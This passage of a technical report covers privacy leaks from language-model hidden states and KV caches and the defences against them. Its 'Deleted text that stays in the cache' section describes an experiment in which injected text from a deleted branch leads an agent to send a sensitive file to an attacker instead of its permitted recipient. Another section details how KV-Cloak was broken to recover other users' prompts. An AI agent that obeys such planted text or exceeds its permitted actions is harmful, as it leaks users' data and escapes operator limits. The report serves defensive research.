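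The researchers also report recovering users' prompts, with the key word correct in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. But every prompt told the model to say "hello" followed by the key word, so the model was also producing the key word at that moment. These tests don't show that an attacker could recover something the user typed and the model never repeated.

The conditions also favoured the attack. The researchers placed their probe on the circuit board at the processor and fixed the processor's speed. The device signalled when the relevant calculation began. They had about 2,400 recordings of each word and took the training and test recordings from the same collection. Alhalawani and colleagues expect that attackers could work around changes in processor speed and differences between sessions, but they didn't test this.

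Suggested defences against leaks during computation are shielding the device, randomising the order of its calculations, and disguising the numbers it works with. Encrypting stored states doesn't prevent these leaks, because the chip normally has to decrypt the numbers before it can use them.

### Deleted text that stays in the cache

AI agents often abandon an approach and go back to an earlier point. The application then removes the abandoned steps from its transcript but may keep using the old KV cache to save time. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested the effects of this reuse in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*.

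In the main test, an agent had permission to send a sensitive file only to a recipient called finance-desk. During an abandoned attempt, it read text that named an attacker's address instead. The application deleted that attempt and told the agent to finish the task. In one version, the session kept its old cache, and in the other, the software rebuilt the cache from the remaining transcript. The model received exactly the same new tokens in both versions.

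The agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 tests with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt cache. In all 63 tests, the old cache led to the same outcome as leaving the deleted text in the prompt. When the researchers overwrote only the attacker's name in the old branch with neutral tokens of the same length, all 25 failures disappeared. The failures were therefore caused by the content of the deleted text, not the length of the cache.

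Two of the seven models sent the file to the attacker in all nine of their tests, while three never did. But those three also had the deleted text in their caches, so an operator can't confirm a deletion by checking that the model behaves well afterwards.

The problem affects applications that keep a session's cache. The automatic caches in serving software such as vLLM reuse entries only when a new request contains the same text, so deleted text can't influence the reply. But the old entries may remain in memory until they are overwritten, and an investigator or intruder with a copy of that memory could decode them.

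Zhang and Yang found three fixes that worked every time: rebuilding the cache, cutting it off where the abandoned attempt began, and restoring a copy saved before that point. Only rebuilding or restoring a saved copy works for a recurrent state. Deleting a message properly also means deleting any checkpoints the software saved after the model read it.

### Short retention and encryption

The simplest protection is to let few people read the states and to delete them soon. Deleted states must be computed again if they are needed. In Luo and colleagues' test of Llama-3.1-8B, processing a prompt took about 3.4 seconds per gigabyte of cache. At 16 bits per number, a gigabyte covers about 8,000 tokens, so a user who returns to a long conversation after its cache has been deleted may wait several extra seconds. Giving each customer a separate cache also means processing the same system prompt many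 times.

Encryption lets the operator keep the cache, but Luo and colleagues rejected it as too slow. They measured 3.0 seconds per gigabyte for AES, the standard method, which is nearly as long as computing the cache from scratch. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured a similar speed in *When Shuffling Fails*, where encrypting the cache for a prompt of 512 to 767 tokens took about 555 milliseconds, or roughly three to four seconds per gigabyte.

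Yi and colleagues attribute the delay to encrypting on the main processor and copying data between it and the graphics card. Modern server processors have built-in AES instructions and can encrypt well over a gigabyte per second on a single core, so slow software probably explains both figures. OpenAI's use of encrypted storage also suggests encryption is practical for large providers.

Yi and colleagues' system, VEILKV, also checks that nobody has altered or swapped a stored cache. It keeps one copy of any text that customers are allowed to share, and ties the rest of each cache to its owner, its request and the current key version. It rejected all 493,640 attempts to misuse or change stored data, and the caches it restored were identical to the originals. But anyone who obtains the keys can read everything, and the prototype only simulated the protected hardware that would guard them.

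Encryption and protected hardware work well together because the keys are small enough to stay inside an enclave even when the cache is too large. Homomorphic encryption would let the chip compute on encrypted numbers, but Luo and colleagues consider it far too slow for this purpose.

### KV-Cloak's transformation and how it failed

To avoid the delay of encryption, Luo and colleagues designed KV-Cloak, which scrambles each block of the cache with matrix multiplications. The keys for a block of 16 tokens form a matrix $K$ with one row per token, and KV-Cloak stores

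$$K' = S\hat{P}(K + A)M$$

The matrix $\hat{P}$ shuffles the rows, while the secret matrices $S$ and $M$ mix the rows and the columns. $A$ adds a marker made of unusually large numbers. To read the block, the software undoes $S$, finds the marker by its size and subtracts it. It doesn't need to undo the shuffle, because each key already contains its token's position and attention sums the values, so their order doesn't matter. The same method protects the values.

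KV-Cloak does most of the computation with $M$ in advance, by changing the model's weights, so it added only 15 milliseconds per gigabyte. Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.8% on a broad multiple-choice exam with or without KV-Cloak. When Luo and colleagues' own three attacks were used against KV-Cloak, the text they recovered was no closer to the original than a random string.

Yi and colleagues showed that an attacker can feasibly work out the secret matrices, because $S$, $M$ and $A$ stay the same from one request to the next and the attacker can choose a prompt for which the shuffle $\hat{P}$ makes almost no difference. Luo and colleagues had argued that this was infeasible because $\hat{P}$ is new for every block and 16 rows can be in about 21 trillion different orders.

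Suppose a block has three rows and the prompt repeats a single word, so every row is the same, say 5. If the marker adds 100 to one row, the six possible shuffles produce only three results: (105, 5, 5), (5, 105, 5) and (5, 5, 105). Subtracting one result from another cancels the 5s and leaves only the marker. In a real block there are 16 results instead of 21 trillion, and the differences between them reveal the secrets. The marker creates these differences, although Luo and colleagues added it partly because they had noticed that repeated words weaken the shuffle.

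An attacker who knows the secrets can remove the protection from other customers' caches and look up each first-layer value in a table of the vocabulary. Yi and colleagues recovered every token in the complete blocks of 3,000 real prompts, using 11 models. They didn't recover the order of the tokens within each block. When a language model tried to restore it, it put only 28.6% of the tokens in the right place and reconstructed one of 602 prompts exactly. The order may not matter if the attacker wants a password or card number. With the surrounding text and a list of 100 candidates, an attacker could use the recovered tokens to identify the correct value 97.5% of the time.

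The attacker must be able to read the stored caches and send prompts that KV-Cloak protects with the same secrets it uses for the victim's prompts. When the researchers changed the secrets, recovery with the old ones fell to 0.4%, so using new secrets for every request would stop this attack. Yi and colleagues caution that a modified scheme isn't secure just because one attack fails. Luo and colleagues acknowledged the flaw on 17 November 2026.

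There is also some doubt about KV-Cloak's accuracy. When Yi and colleagues passed a cache through KV-Cloak using 16-bit numbers, the model's output scores matched the unprotected model's, within a set tolerance, in only about 1% of checks. This is probably because adding large numbers and then subtracting them loses digits. The errors seem to have had little effect on the exam scores, but they would interfere with a re-run check. Encryption restores every bit, so it is better for states that someone may need as evidence.

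### Adding noise

Słowikowski and Majewski suggest adding random noise to hidden states but warn that this would reduce the states' quality. Luo and colleagues tried adding noise to KV caches. In the table, a recovery score of 1 means the attacker's text was identical to the original.

| Model | Exam score without noise | Exam score with noise | Recovery despite noise (first / middle / last layer) |
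|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.304 | 0.016 | 0.11 / 0.94 / 0.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0.335 | 0.262 | 0.97 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Distilled | 0.584 | 0.108 | 0.53 / 0.27 / 0.82 |

Adding noise to the cache made the models much worse without protecting the text, because an attacker with the whole cache can pick the layer that works best for reconstructing the text. More noise reduced the exam scores almost to zero.

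Bell looked for a better compromise between privacy and usefulness for single hidden states, but none of 1,536 noise settings was even moderately good at both. One design put the noise where it would confuse an attacker most for a given loss of prediction quality. On Mistral-7B, an attacker who compared states in the ordinary way found the right text only 7% of the time, but one who knew how the noise was distributed, and so gave less weight to the noisy directions, found it every time.

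Another design defeated all the attackers in the test, but it made the model's predictions much worse. Bell had more success with a new kind of model that separates the information needed for prediction from the rest of its memory. This model has to be trained from scratch, however, and predicts text less well than an ordinary model.

### Storing fewer bits

Quantisation, or storing numbers with fewer bits, also discards some information, but it has not been a reliable defence so far. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every prompt from models with 4-bit weights. Von Strauss found no collisions after rounding the states themselves to 8 bits, though rounding to 4 bits caused some.

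*On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (2026) gives some evidence that quantisation helps, based on tests of networks that recognise people. Faces were harder to reconstruct from the intermediate states of every quantised version. But in a similar test with palm prints, an early layer still revealed blurred palm lines at 3 bits.

Quantisation can even create a leak. Dynamic quantisation sets its rounding according to the data passing through the model at that moment. If a service processes several customers' requests together, one customer's text can affect how the numbers computed from another's are rounded. *Quantamination* (2026) used this effect to recover between 99.6% and 100% of the tokens in other users' text. The three models were tiny, with at most 135 million parameters, but an operator should still set the rounding separately for each customer.

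### Differential privacy for training data

None of these defences hides training data from someone who has the weights. The best-known method for that is differential privacy, which limits how much a single training record can influence the finished model. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a training procedure that includes some randomness. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

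$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the developer would have been almost as likely to get the same model without the record, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for exceptions.

This limits membership tests. The share of members a test catches can be at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times its false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 2$ and a false-positive rate of 1%, no test can catch more than about 7.4% of members, however much computing power the tester has. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the multiplier is almost 3,000, so the limit is useless at that false-positive rate. Luo and colleagues' noisy caches had an $\varepsilon$ of 100 million, which is too large to guarantee any protection in practice.

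Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting the size of each example's gradient and adding noise to the sum of the gradients at every training step. Abadi and colleagues introduced this method for neural networks in 2016. With $\varepsilon = 8$, it lowered their models' accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points on handwritten digits and about 7 on small photographs.

The loss in performance is greater for language models. In 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of 2, and said it performed comparably to ordinary models from about five years earlier. The privacy guarantee applies to single sequences of 1,024 tokens. If the same private fact appears in four sequences, the effective $\varepsilon$ for that fact rises to 8, so developers also need to remove duplicates.

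Training a model with differential privacy does not protect the people who later use it, because their prompts remain just as easy to recover from its KV cache.

### Whether states and weights are personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people rights over their personal data, including the right to have it deleted. The Hamburg regulator's 2024 paper treats weights as free of personal data and concludes that merely storing a model doesn't count as processing such data. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*, the regulator also accepts that people can request access to an AI system's inputs and outputs, or ask to have them corrected or deleted.

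Nikolaou and colleagues call for treating hidden states like the user's text. This fits well with the Hamburg position, because a stored cache is essentially an input in another format. Treating them this way would mean that Anthropic still holds the user's text for as long as the cache stays in memory, even under zero data retention.

The status of weights is more controversial. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch notes that other regulators disagree with Hamburg. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, responded to a request from Ireland with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion rejects the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data about people in the training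 set, or that queries could produce such data. National regulators must judge this case by case, considering all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), has since stated that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

The Board's reasoning about models is easy to apply to a full KV cache. The provider has the weights and can recover the text, so a cache of a conversation about an identifiable person is very likely personal data. A single hidden state is less clear-cut, because current methods usually recover only approximate content from it. But a guess about a user's age or health can be personal data if the operator links it to an account.

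In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data about people can be personal data for one holder but not for another who has no realistic way to identify them. A storage company that holds encrypted caches without the key may therefore have fewer data protection duties than the operator who created them.

Courts have also disagreed about weights in copyright cases. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, don't contain copies of Getty Images' photographs. A week later a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that the models could reproduce. Neither ruling decides the question under the GDPR, but the Munich one makes it harder to argue that weights are too abstract to contain anyone's data.

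### Deciding what to keep

Operators have a conflict of interest here. The states that would let an investigator find out what an agent had read also contain the private text of everyone who used it. There are four main options:

| Option | What an investigator can do later | Privacy risk | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the states readable | Recover the text, test a log, and apply new tools as they appear | Any intruder or curious employee can do the same | Large storage costs and the heaviest legal duties |
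| Encrypt them under a key that someone else holds | The same, once the key-holder agrees | Low, unless the key leaks | Someone has to run the key service and decide who gets access |
| Keep only alarms | See that a detector flagged the session | Low, though an alarm can itself reveal something private | Nobody can recheck the alarm or ask a new question |
| Delete everything | Rely on transcripts and records from other machines | Lowest, if deletion reaches every copy | Missing or edited transcripts may be impossible to check |

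Keeping readable states is hard to justify when the operator also has a reliable transcript from which to recompute them. European law also weighs against keeping them, because under the EDPB's opinion, an operator who relies on a "legitimate interest" in keeping personal data has to consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose.

Alarms use few resources and reveal little, but they only detect what someone thought to check for in advance. They can also be wrong, and if a verbaliser writes that a user was planning a crime and the operator then deletes the state, the user can't disprove the claim. An operator who uses alarms should keep the underlying state, encrypted, until someone has reviewed the alarm.

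With the second option, the operator encrypts each state as the session runs, using a public key whose private key is held by an auditor or another outside body. The operator can then add to the archive but can't read it. Speed matters less than it does for a working cache, because the user doesn't have to wait for the encryption. Each session should have its own key, so the key-holder can delete one person's data by destroying one key. As with any state meant for checking a log, the operator should hand over the encrypted copy, or a hash of it, immediately.

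An operator can save space by keeping only occasional hidden states, which should be enough to check a log. For a 100,000-token session, the full KV cache of Llama-3.1-8B takes about 13 gigabytes, while one hidden state every 500 tokens takes 1.6 megabytes. The gaps also make a token-by-token search infeasible for an intruder. The remaining states could still reveal topics and personal attributes, so they need encryption too.

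For ordinary chats, deleting the states within minutes is probably best. The case for an encrypted archive is stronger for agents that can spend money or change other people's systems, particularly if they can also edit their own logs.
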